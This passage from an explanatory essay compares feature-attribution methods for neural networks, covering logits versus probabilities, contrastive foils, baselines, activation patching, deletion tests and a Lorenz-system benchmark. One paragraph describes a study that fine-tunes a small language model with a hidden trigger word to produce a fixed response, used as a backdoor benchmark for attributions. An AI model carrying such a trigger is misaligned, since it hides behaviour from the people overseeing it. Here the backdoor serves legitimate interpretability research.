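| Clearer wheels | 7, 6, 0 | 0.731 | 1 | 7 |
| Rear of the vehicle hidden | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 3 | 4 |
| Taller body | 6, 7, 0 | 0.269 | −1 | 6 |

Clearer wheels add 2 to the car logit but barely change the probability of "car". Hiding the rear, which looks a bit like a truck's, lowers the car logit by 1 but makes "car" much more likely. A taller body raises the logit but makes "car" much less likely. A heatmap of the car logit would therefore show positive contributions from the wheels and the taller body, and a negative contribution from hiding the rear.

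"More likely" is ambiguous here because hiding the rear makes "car" more likely relative to "truck" but less likely relative to "cat". The log-odds of "car" against "cat" fall from 5 to 4.

The slopes show where the rivals come in. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p(c) = f_c − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The slope of the term on the right is the sum of the exponentials' slopes divided by the sum of the exponentials. Each exponential's slope is exp(fⱼ) · ∇fⱼ, and exp(fⱼ) divided by the sum is p(j). So

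∇ log p(c) = ∇f_c − Σⱼ p(j) · ∇fⱼ

The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. If the wheels have slopes of 2, 2 and 0 for the three logits, the average is 1.99, so the log-probability of "car" has a slope of only 2 − 1.99 = 0.01. For a change with slopes of −1, −3 and 0, the average is −1.53, so the log-probability of "car" has a slope of −1 − (−1.53) = 0.53.

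Because the probabilities add up to 1, one can rewrite the right-hand side as a sum of comparisons with each rival:

∇ log p(c) = Σ p(j) · (∇f_c − ∇fⱼ), over all j other than c

Dividing the gradient of log p(c) by 1 − p(c) gives the gradient of the log-odds, in which the weights of the alternatives add up to 1. In this photograph, "truck" has 98% of the weight and "cat" has 2%. So someone who asks what would make "car" more likely, without naming an alternative, is in effect asking what would make it more likely relative to "truck". The weights depend on the network's probabilities, so the main alternative may be different for another picture.

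A drawback of using probabilities as the target is that they flatten out. Against a single rival, raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, but raising them from 7 to 8 lifts it only from 0.9991 to 0.9997. This is the bicycle model's saturation, now at the output, and it is a decent reason to explain logits instead. Log-odds also avoid the flattening, and they keep the comparison with the rivals.

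### A quantity that every logit shares

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out of the softmax. This holds even if the number depends on the image. Suppose an engineer adds 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel to all three logits. Every photograph keeps its probabilities, but the gradient of every logit now has a huge value at that pixel.

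*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of the image network VGG19 whose logit heatmaps highlight the upper left corner whatever the picture shows, while its probability heatmaps are unchanged. The problem can also arise without tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that training the same network twice could produce two models with the same outputs near a given input but very different logit gradients.

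Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". They name several well-known methods that rely on these quantities, including their own FullGrad.

The conclusion is right about predictions but too strong in general. Rearranging the formula for log p(c) splits every logit into two parts:

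f_c = log p(c) + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

For the photograph, the car logit of 5 is the sum of −0.32 and 5.32. All the classes share the 5.32, and only the −0.32 concerns the choice of "car". When clearer wheels raise the car logit by 2, about 1.996 of the increase is in the shared part.

The shared part may still carry information. Srinivas and Fleuret wondered why logit gradients usually look sensible if they could be anything. They hypothesized that the logits also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like, so that a car logit is high when the image is typical of car pictures. To test this, they trained a network on small photographs with an extra training term that pushed this rough model closer to the real data. The network's accuracy dropped from 78.0% to 72.2%, but its gradients became more structured and, by their measures, explained more. Pushing the rough model away from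 the data made the gradients worse. If they are right, the gradient of the car logit shows what would make the picture more typical of cars. That answers a meaningful question, but a different one from why the network chose "car" over "truck".

Subtracting one logit from another removes anything they share, so the engineer's trick with the corner pixel has no effect on the gradient of f(car) − f(truck), or on log-probabilities or log-odds. Srinivas and Fleuret also advise that researchers who test heatmaps by deleting pixels should measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than the logit, because a change in the logit may only show that the damaged picture is less typical.

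Researchers often don't state which target they are explaining, though the choice can affect which method looks best. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods that average gradients along a path did better when explaining logits, while methods that build heatmaps from a network's late layers tended to do better with probabilities. For plain gradient methods, the better target varied.

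### Facts and foils

Philosophers noticed the missing alternative long before machine learning researchers had to deal with it. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) divides a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact to explain, the contrast-class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, and the relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. Suppose someone asks why Adam ate the apple. If the alternative is eating a pear, it helps to know that Eve offered him an apple. If the alternative is refusing the apple, the person probably wants to know Adam's motives.

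For a classifier that outputs "car", the topic is "car" and the contrast-class is the list of classes it competes with. The relevance relation can be about either slopes or contributions. Two people can both ask "why car rather than truck?" while one wants to know what would widen the gap between the two classes (slopes) and the other wants to know what produced it (contributions).

Van Fraassen also argues that a good answer can make the topic less probable. Imagine 1,000 possible outcomes, ten of which have a probability of 0.099 each. New information lowers one of the ten to 0.090 and makes all the others very unlikely. That outcome now stands out from every rival, although its own probability has fallen. (The chapter gives each rival 0.00001 afterwards, which leaves most of the probability unaccounted for. About 0.0009 each would make the figures add up, and the point survives.)

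The same thing can happen in the three-class network. If a change to the photograph moves the logits for "car", "truck" and "cat" from 5, 4 and 0 to 5, 2 and 6, the log-odds of "car" against "truck" rise from 1 to 3. Yet p(car) drops from 0.727 to 0.265, because "cat" now has the highest logit. The change is therefore evidence against a car, even though it favors a car over a truck.

The rejected alternative is usually called the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) credits the terms "fact" and "foil" to the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) argues that explaining something means giving its causes. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought these ideas to computer scientists. Its review of the social sciences concludes that people ask why one thing happened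 instead of another, even when they don't name the other thing.

Miller illustrates this with an imaginary system that identifies spiders, beetles, bees and flies. When a user asks why a picture shows a spider instead of a beetle, the system answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. In the paper's simplified table, the absence of a stinger separates spiders from bees but not from beetles, which also lack one. The user then objects that an octopus can also have eight legs, and the system can only reply that it classifies arthropods. A neural network has the same limitation, because a class without a logit can't serve as a foil.

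Some philosophers deny that every why-question is contrastive. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers 2017) reviews the dispute. Humphreys and Markwick, for example, object that a person can wonder why a piece of copper burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red. A defender of the contrastive view can always reply that the question is why it burned green rather than not green, but Ruben calls that kind of addition "just a tedious pleonasm".

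Lipton's best argument on the other side is that an answer to a contrastive question can fail to answer the plain one. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a full explanation, which would cover every way the event could have failed to happen. Nobody can ever give a full explanation, so he thinks the dispute is mostly about the use of a word.

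A classifier has a finite list of alternatives, and the log-odds formula combines the contrasts with all of them. "Car rather than not car" therefore means subtracting the other classes' logits, so the phrase is not redundant. The objectors are right, though, that someone can sensibly ask why the car logit is 5 without having another class in mind, just as they might ask about any other number inside the network. This is a mistake only if they present the answer as the reason for the prediction.

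### A three that is not an eight

A foil is an output used for comparison, and a baseline is an input used for comparison. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* notes that people often confuse the corresponding kinds of explanation, contrastive and counterfactual. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one outcome occurred rather than another, while a counterfactual explanation identifies changes to the input that would produce another outcome.

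Samek and colleagues use a handwritten 3 to explain what a good heatmap looks like. A map that marks all the ink is not very useful, because the ink alone does not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The strongest evidence for a 3 includes the gap on the left, where an 8 or a 9 would have a stroke.

Let u and l be the amount of ink in the upper left and lower left gaps of the 3, from 0 to 1. Both are 0 for a 3 and both are 1 for an 8, while a 9 fills only the upper gap. An invented network might compute these logits:

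- for "3": 5 − 2u − 2l
- for "8": 1 + 3u + 3l
- for "9": 2 + 4u − 3l

The model classifies all three digits correctly. Because it is linear, each gap's contribution to the margin of "3" over its foil is the weight times the difference from the baseline.

| Baseline | Foil | Upper gap | Lower gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty image | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An 8 | none | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| An 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
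| A 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| An 8 | 9 | 6 | −1 | 5 |

With an empty baseline, the gaps where strokes are missing receive no credit, just as black pixels receive none against a black image. This is true even when the foil is 8. The gaps receive credit only when the baseline has ink in them, and the foil then determines how much. When the foil is 9, the upper gap receives all the credit.

The bottom row uses an 8 as the baseline and "9" as the foil. This comparison is legitimate but odd, and the −1 would puzzle anyone who didn't know that ink in the lower gap counts against "9" even more than against "3". Unless there is a reason not to, it makes sense to choose a baseline that the network would classify as the foil.

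### "Barking" rather than "crying"

Language models choose each token, a word or part of a word, from tens of thousands of candidates, so an explanation without a foil (a specific alternative to compare against) has to cover grammar, meaning and tone at once. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the most credit to the last word of the prompt, here "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing" but doesn't separate "barking" from "crying" or "walking". The contrastive explanation points to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

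The method is simple. Before computing anything else, Yin and Neubig subtract the foil's output from the target's. Their version of occlusion, which they call erasure, gives token i the score

[q(target) − q(target without i)] − [q(foil) − q(foil without i)]

where q is the model's output for a token. The left-hand bracket is the usual occlusion score, and the other one is the same score for the foil. The formula contains both comparisons, one with another output and one with an input in which the numbers that represent token i are all zero. If q is a logit, anything that all the logits share cancels out.

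A test of this idea used pairs of sentences such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", in which one known word, here "teenagers", determines which ending is grammatical. Across 12 such patterns and two models, contrastive explanations generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow when the deciding word was further from the end.

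This test suits contrastive explanations. "Teenagers" is the reason to expect "themselves" rather than "herself", but the verb "helping" may be a better reason to expect a pronoun at all. An ordinary explanation that marks "helping" could be correct about the model and still score lower, because the test is about the choice between one pronoun and a specific alternative, the foil. The result confirms that explaining such a choice requires a foil, but it doesn't show that contrastive explanations are better overall.

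Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time. An explanation that multiplied gradients by inputs raised this to 64.0%, and its contrastive version raised it to 65.6%. With erasure, accuracy was 63.1% for the ordinary explanation and 64.6% for the contrastive version. The paper reports these gains as significant, but they are small. The students called 65% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 47% of the ordinary ones, which is a much larger difference.

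A user who doesn't know which of 10,000 words to choose as the foil may not have to try them all, because a single foil can often stand for a whole kind of alternative. When Yin and Neubig grouped foils by the evidence that separated them from a target, related words ended up together. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". For "man", one group contained "fruit", "ship" and other words for things that are not alive.

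### Patching a fact about Paris

The same two choices arise when researchers study a language model's internals instead of its input. Activation patching tests which internal components matter for an answer by copying their outputs, or activations, from one run of the model into another. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the experimenter has to choose an original prompt, an altered prompt, a place in the network, and a number to measure. The altered prompt is the baseline, and the foil is usually part of the measurement.

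*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The clean run uses this prompt, and the program stores the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome". The patched run also uses the Colosseum prompt, but replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run. If the model's output moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer.

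A common measure is the logit difference, LD = f(Paris) − f(Rome). Dividing by the full gap between the two prompts gives the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores:

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose only three cities compete, with the following made-up logits.

| Run | Logits of Paris, Rome, London | p(Paris) | Restored, against Rome | Restored, against London |
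|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12, 8, 6 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 7, 11, 6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch component A | 9, 13, 8 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch component B | 7, 7, 6 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Patch component C | 9, 11, 6 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Component A raises the logits for all the cities equally. It would look important if we measured only the "Paris" logit, although it doesn't make "Paris" more likely relative to the other cities. Component B lowers the "Rome" logit, so it would look useless on that measure. But B matters twice as much as C in explaining why "Paris" is more likely than "Rome". C also helps explain why "Paris" is more likely than "London", while B does not.

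The denominator for the foil "Rome" is 4 − (−4) = 8. *Beyond Patching* (2026) treats this spread as the standard measure of signal strength. It is the difference between Paris and Rome on one prompt minus the same difference on the other, so it has the same form as the erasure score for "barking".

If the experimenter replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Louvre in the prompt, the model would still answer "Paris", leaving almost nothing to restore. The components that link landmarks to cities would therefore receive no credit.

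A more popular alternative is to add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda compared the two kinds of corruption on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the results had a clear peak around layer 16 of the model GPT-2 XL, in line with an influential earlier claim about where such models process facts. Across their settings, this peak was two to five times as high as when they swapped in another real subject. The peak may still be real, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper result. But the model rarely or never encounters noised inputs, a weakness noise shares with grey patches. A noised prompt also has no answer of its own, so the experimenters had to use "Rome" from the other prompt as the foil.

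In another task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that one component helps by detecting that "John" appears twice. When noise was used as the baseline, the measurements suggested that this component hurts performance. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise had largely destroyed the component's normal behaviour, so the wrong sign probably came from the baseline.

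One can copy clean activations into the corrupted run or corrupted ones into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Copying clean activations tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted ones tests whether the answer depends on it. In the bicycle model that needs only one wheel, for instance, either wheel is enough for the full score, but neither is necessary.

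*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches 160 pairs of prompts in a model with 36 layers. It treats switches from a short-term to a long-term answer separately from switches the other way, because the model may handle the two differently. It reports the log-probability of each answer as well as the logit difference, which shows whether a patch made the clean answer more likely or the other answer less likely.

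Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measures that are roughly linear in the logits, since probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, also avoids probabilities in its patching experiments, because probabilities gave a noisy signal where the model was already suppressing the correct answer.

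The choice can also determine which components researchers find. In the task with John and Mary, two known components work against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda swapped the names in the prompt and detected both components when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured the probability of the correct name. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) raises a concern about components like B in the table, which help the right answer by suppressing the wrong ones. It measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the average logit of all four options, so the foil is the whole set of options.

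*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the log-probability of the correct answer, so every other possible answer serves as a foil in proportion to its probability. The baseline prompt is a different sum for addition, and the same question with its options reordered for multiple-choice science. Patching the sums can reveal any component that handles the numbers. Patching the science questions mostly reveals components that track the position of the correct option, because the fact is the same in both prompts. A component that supplies the fact could therefore be essential to the answer and still show almost no effect.

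## What experiments show when the explanations are compared

Activation patching changes one part of a network and measures the effect on the output. The deletion test similarly changes the input. It destroys the parts of an image that a heatmap ranks highest, one after another, and measures how fast the network's score falls. A steep fall suggests that the heatmap found parts the network relied on.

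Samek and colleagues used this test in 2015 to compare LRP with sensitivity maps and with deconvolution, an older method that traces the output back to patterns in the image. They took 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which has more pictures of single objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. At each step they replaced the highest-ranked remaining patch, 9 by 9 pixels, with random values. After 100 steps they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness, and summarised each method by the average drop in the score:

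AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of steps, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and its final value is averaged over all the images.

LRP lowered the score fastest in all three collections, with deconvolution second and sensitivity last. On SUN397, sensitivity did worse than destroying patches in random order. An uninformative order would have tied with the random one, so the patches that the sensitivity maps ranked highest must have tended to matter less than average. Samek and colleagues point out that the network had been trained on MIT Places, not SUN397, which may have made its slopes unreliable for the unfamiliar pictures. That is plausible, because sensitivity initially beat the random order on MIT Places with the same network, but they did not test the explanation separately.

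They also counted the smaller file size of LRP's compressed heatmaps in its favour, for example 154 KB against 183 KB for sensitivity on SUN397. This is weak evidence, because an uninformative heatmap, such as one with a single red pixel in the corner, would compress better than either.

### What a large replacement measures

The linear model from the first section, f = 2 + 3a + 0.5b at a = 0.1 and b = 8, shows how much the outcome depends on the kind of change. Ranking by slope puts a first, while ranking by contribution from a zero baseline puts b first.

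| Change made at each step | Score if a changes first | Score if b changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 | 6.3, 6.0, 2.0 | 6.3, 2.3, 2.0 |
| Lower the feature by 0.1 | 6.3, 6.0, 5.95 | 6.3, 6.25, 5.95 |

The ranking by contribution performs better in the top row and the ranking by slope performs better in the bottom row, because each makes the score fall sooner there.

The 2015 experiment resembles the top row. In a linear model, replacing feature i with random values that average m lowers the score by wᵢ · (xᵢ − m) on average, which is the feature's contribution relative to a baseline of m. The deletion test is therefore a comparison with a baseline, here random noise, and it favours methods that approximately divide the resulting difference in score among the features. It does not test whether sensitivity maps correctly show the effect of small changes.

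Samek and colleagues argue that the test gives LRP no artificial advantage, since it makes no use of conservation. They chose random values on purpose, because they count a region as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Both points are reasonable, but a test that doesn't use conservation can still favour one question over another. They come close to saying this when they write that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem" and that gradients require a move "in a very particular direction" to lower the prediction. Yet they call sensitivity analysis's explanations of the classifier's decision suboptimal, which is fair only if explaining the decision means finding the parts the network needs most.

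Some of LRP's lead may come from its use of signed relevance values. The sensitivity maps combined the slopes for red, green and blue into one positive number, so a patch whose loss would raise the score could rank as high as one whose loss would lower it. LRP puts patches with negative relevance at the bottom of its ranking. Samek and colleagues did not run a fairer test of unsigned sensitivity, which would change the highest-ranked patches very slightly and measure how far the score moves in either direction.

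In 2017, Samek and colleagues reported the image test with another network, GoogLeNet, and added a text test. They took 4,154 newsgroup posts, deleted the most important words by setting their inputs to 0, and tracked the network's accuracy. LRP did better than sensitivity in both tests, and they concluded from the image test that LRP "objectively provides better explanations". They said sensitivity did poorly because it accounts for a variation of the score and not the score itself. That explanation weakens the claim of objectivity, since it means that the test and sensitivity were about different quantities. In the text test, LRP also shared a baseline with the test, because the basic LRP rule uses 0 as its reference.

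### What to put in place of the deleted pixels

If a deletion test includes a baseline, changing the baseline should change which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Back to the Baseline* with more than 15 methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the network the same and varied only what replaced the deleted pixels, using 11 replacements that included zeros, the mean value, added noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, and the same happened with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

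They also show that the problem exists in a linear model. If the test sets features to zero, the best order ranks them by weight times value, which is the order given by Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline and by occlusion with zeros. If it adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead, the best order depends only on the weights, which are the slopes. In the model above, the noise changes the score by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on average through a and by 0.25 through b, and it makes no difference that b is currently 8. (Picard and colleagues say that the largest weights should then come first. But this noise is never negative, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive, and the lowest scores come from starting with the smallest weights. Their point that the values no longer matter survives the correction.)

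"Deletion" refers both to tests that set features to zero, which measure contributions, and to tests that add noise, which measure slopes. A researcher could therefore make either kind of method score better by choosing the test, without changing the network or the heatmaps.

The insertion test works in reverse, starting with an image made entirely of replacement pixels and restoring the highest-ranked real pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings were much more stable across replacements. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, as measured by the distance between their internal representation and that of the nearest training image, while most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. The stable ranking may therefore mainly reflect how the network handles unusual inputs. Picard and colleagues also tried insertion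 minus deletion, a combined score that other researchers had proposed, and its rankings still changed with the replacement.

A good replacement would remove the information in a patch without making the image strange, but none of the standard ones did both. Many of them weren't neutral either, since the network confidently assigned a class to images made entirely of replacement pixels. Software that fills the gap with realistic scenery can put the same information back. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. The software would replace the snow with more snow, so the score would hardly fall even though the heatmap had correctly marked the background.

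Picard and colleagues propose generating an image for each network that brings the features entering its last layer close to zero. They found that this image removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. It's a sensible way to define an empty image, but it doesn't make the test neutral, because the fall in the score is still measured against one particular kind of picture. The replacement should match the comparison the user has in mind. If an engineer wants to know why a photograph scores higher than a blurred copy, the test should blur the patches. An attribution method that uses the same baseline will then rightly have an advantage.

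### Checking against known equations

Deletion tests rank explanations when the correct one is unknown. Another approach is to build a problem whose correct explanation is known in advance. Mamalakis and colleagues did this in 2022 with the additive benchmark mentioned earlier, whose output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. According to Higgs and colleagues, the benchmark showed that sensitivities and attributions are distinct quantities.

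Saturation alone makes the two kinds of explanation differ. When an input is saturated, small changes to it no longer affect the output, so a sensitivity map would correctly leave it blank. The same map would score badly if someone graded it against the inputs' true contributions to the output.

Even in an additive model, the true contributions depend on a choice of where each input's function equals zero, which amounts to choosing a baseline. Adding 1 to one input's function and subtracting 1 from another's changes their contributions but never the model's output. An additive model also has no interactions, so it can't be used to test how methods divide them among inputs.

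In an August 2026 study, Higgs and colleagues looked for a known answer in a system that does have interactions, the Lorenz system, whose state consists of three numbers, x, y and z. They trained a network to take the current state and forecast the state a quarter of a time unit later, which is 25 steps of the program that solves the equations. At each of 500 states, they scored each of the three inputs for each of the three outputs, which gave 4,500 scores per explanation method. They compared seven methods: slopes, value times slope, three LRP rules, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values.

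They also built three references from the equations alone. The first consists of the true slopes of the forecast. The second multiplies these slopes by the current values, for comparison with value times slope and LRP. The third averages the true slopes along the path from the mean state to the current state and multiplies the averages by the distance between the two states, for comparison with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

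One of the Lorenz equations is simple enough to work through by hand. In it, z changes at the rate xy − (8/3)z. At x = 3, y = 4 and z = 27, the rate is 12 − 72 = −60.

| Calculation | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 4 | 3 | −2.67 |
| Value times slope | 12 | 12 | −72 |
| Average slope times distance from (0, 0, 24) | 6 | 6 | −8 |

The bottom row adds up to 4, the difference between −60 and the baseline's rate of −64. The most important input is x when judged by slope and z when judged by either of the other calculations. This disagreement can't be an error, because every row is exact and there is no network that could have learned something wrongly.

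In the full experiment, sensitivity scores had almost no signed correlation (−0.08 to 0.02) with scores from the methods that have a built-in baseline (value times slope and LRP). When Higgs and colleagues ignored the signs, the correlation rose to as much as 0.35. Heatmaps of absolute values can therefore make the methods look more alike than they are.

The near-zero correlation is partly due to the symmetry of the Lorenz system. Its two lobes are mirror images, with x and y positive on one and mostly negative on the other. At the mirror image of the state above, (−3, −4, 27), the slopes for x and y are −4 and −3, but multiplying each slope by its variable's value still gives 12. The slope and the product therefore have the same sign on one lobe and opposite signs on the other, so for x and y the agreements and disagreements cancel out when the scores are pooled. The same would happen with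 a perfect network. The two quantities do differ, but a correlation of zero exaggerates how unrelated they would be in a system without this symmetry.

Higgs and colleagues then compared each method with the references. Except for the LRP rule that ignores negative inputs, the size of each method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with its own reference and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the others. The signs of the scores separated the methods less clearly. They matched the signs of the method's own reference in 90 to 100% of cases, leaving out the smallest quarter of the true values, and those of another method's reference in 65 to 76%.

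They explain the second range by saying that the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each slope, so all the references share it. This can't be quite right, because at the mirrored state x has a slope of −4 but a value times slope of +12. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with their own conclusion that sign most sharply distinguishes the groups of methods.

The high matching correlations are partly expected, because each reference applies an existing method's formula to the true slopes. A method that uses its reference's formula, such as Integrated Gradients, should resemble that reference whenever the network has learned roughly the right slopes, so the comparison mostly tests the network. The close match for Shapley values and most LRP rules is more informative, because they don't use their references' formulas.

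### Moving the baseline

An appendix to the study changes only the baseline and keeps the network and the method the same. With the mean state as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the two lobes roughly similar importance. When Higgs and colleagues instead used an extreme state at the far left of the left lobe, importance dropped to almost nothing for states near that baseline and grew towards the right lobe. They do not call either result wrong, but they warn that a variable may look important simply because its value is far from the baseline. The temperature study by Mamalakis and colleagues led to the same conclusion, but the system here is small enough to plot in full.

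They also computed Shapley values for each state using real states close to it as the baseline. The results resembled the sensitivity map, with x and y most important between the lobes, where small changes can send the system to one side or the other.

For a single feature, dividing its contribution by its distance from the baseline gives the average slope over that distance. The earlier score of 10x − x² has a slope of 2 at x = 4. The average slope is 6 from a baseline of 0, 3 from a baseline of 3, and 2.1 from a baseline of 3.9. So as the baseline moves towards the input, the attribution per unit of change approaches the sensitivity. The two questions are distinct, but moving the baseline leads gradually from one to the other. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs for altered copies of the input, can also give results close to either answer. Its weights are close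 to the slopes when the alterations are slight, and closer to the features' contributions when whole features are removed.

I would put less weight on the Lorenz picture itself.

Averaging over neighbours on every side should cancel much of the slopes' effect. The study compares the two maps by eye and doesn't report a correlation.

Higgs and colleagues call the Lorenz system a best case. Its equations are fully known, whereas forecasters have only approximate equations for the atmosphere, and a reference built from those would contain their errors. The system has three variables, so random guessing would identify the most important one a third of the time. The study also covers only one trained network and one forecast length. It is good evidence that the formulas measure different things, but much weaker evidence about how much their heatmaps would differ for a photograph with thousands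 of pixels.

### Different questions and plain mistakes

Lee and colleagues call the contradictions between attribution methods the disagreement problem, a name they take from Krishna and colleagues. Some of these contradictions are mistakes, which one can find by comparing methods that explain the same output, use the same baseline and follow the same rule for dividing up the difference. If two such methods still disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

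Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a certain trigger word appears in the prompt, then measured how much of the attribution went to that word. Two of the methods they tested, Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP, both estimate Shapley values, and both used a blank space as the baseline. With the more reliable version of the model, the trigger word got 0.669 of the attribution under Shapley value sampling and 0.135 under KernelSHAP. Lee and colleagues ran the slower sampling method on only 100 prompts instead of 1,000, but that hardly explains such a large gap. On a small network that computes a logical AND, the error was 0.010 for Shapley value sampling and 0.355 for KernelSHAP.

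They blame KernelSHAP's results on the linear model that it fits to a nonlinear network. But Lundberg and Lee designed the fit to return exact Shapley values even for nonlinear models, if it includes every set of features. Using too few sets seems a likelier cause, which would be easy to check by running the program for longer.

Another test doesn't separate errors in an explanation from differences in the question it answers. In the model tested, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they can't affect the probabilities. Lee and colleagues applied DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a baseline input, and penalised any attribution to these features.

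| What DeepLIFT explained | Average error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, with the default settings of the Captum software | 62.9 |
| Logits | 0.991 |
| Logits, with the recommended normalisation | 0.000 |

The 62.9 comes from a bug: Captum applied the normalisation to the probabilities instead of the logits. The 0.991 reflects a real effect, because the shared features do raise the logit. Crediting them is an error only in an explanation of why the network chose one class over another.

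A disagreement can also come from the network. In the Lorenz study, six of the seven methods were furthest from their own references inside the lobes, where the network's slopes were less accurate. A better attribution method would have described those slopes more faithfully but would not have corrected them.

Benchmarks with known answers can also mark a correct calculation as wrong. Lee and colleagues tested features that cancel each other out, and give the example of a patient whose normal temperature means little because of a drug that lowers fever. Let the score be max(0, 2t − 3d), where t is the evidence from the temperature and d is the drug. At t = 1 and d = 1 the score is 0, the same as at a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives 0 to both features, because the drug outweighs the temperature at every point after the baseline on the straight line to the input. Shapley values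 give +1 to the temperature and −1 to the drug, because they average over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding the temperature first raises the score to 2, and adding the drug then returns it to 0. In the other order, the score stays at 0.

Both pairs add up to the correct difference of 0. The Shapley values are more useful to a doctor because they reveal the conflict. In the benchmark's hand-built network, Shapley sampling also had a lower error than Integrated Gradients, 0.055 compared with 0.175. But the benchmark computes its correct answers by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually 0, which is closer to how Shapley values work. Integrated Gradients scores worse there because it moves all the features together, as its definition requires.

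## Which decisions need which explanation

A benchmark that grades a method on the wrong question mostly wastes researchers' time. The costs are higher when someone acts on the answer, and the most damaging mistake is to read a positive attribution as advice to increase the feature. A model with a single feature is enough to show why:

f = x(4 − x)

Suppose the benefit of a medicine at dose x is f(x) = x(4 − x), and a patient currently takes 3 units. The benefit is 3, and it would be 0 with no medicine, so the dose gets an attribution of +3 from a zero baseline. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give this value because there is only one feature to credit. But the slope, 4 − 2x, is −2 at this dose. Cutting the dose to 2 units would raise the benefit to 4, and a doctor who took the +3 as a reason to prescribe 4 units would reduce it to 0.

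The linear model in the first section also had a contribution that pointed the wrong way, −2.7 for a feature with a slope of 3. Dividing that contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the correct slope, because a linear model's average slope is the same as its slope at the input. Here the same division gives 3/3 = +1, which still has the wrong sign. For a baseline dose b, the average slope is 1 − b, so it would point the doctor in the right direction only if the baseline were above 1. Only someone who already knew the curve could tell whether a baseline was high enough.

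An attribution of zero isn't safe to act on either. At a dose of 4, the benefit is the same as with no medicine, so the attribution is 0, but reducing the dose would help a lot. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a cancer-trial study that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

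### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem affects many curves besides this one. Here is the medicine model next to two others, each with a baseline of 0 and a present value of 3.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 3 | Attribution | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(4 − x) | 0 | 3 | +3 | −2 |
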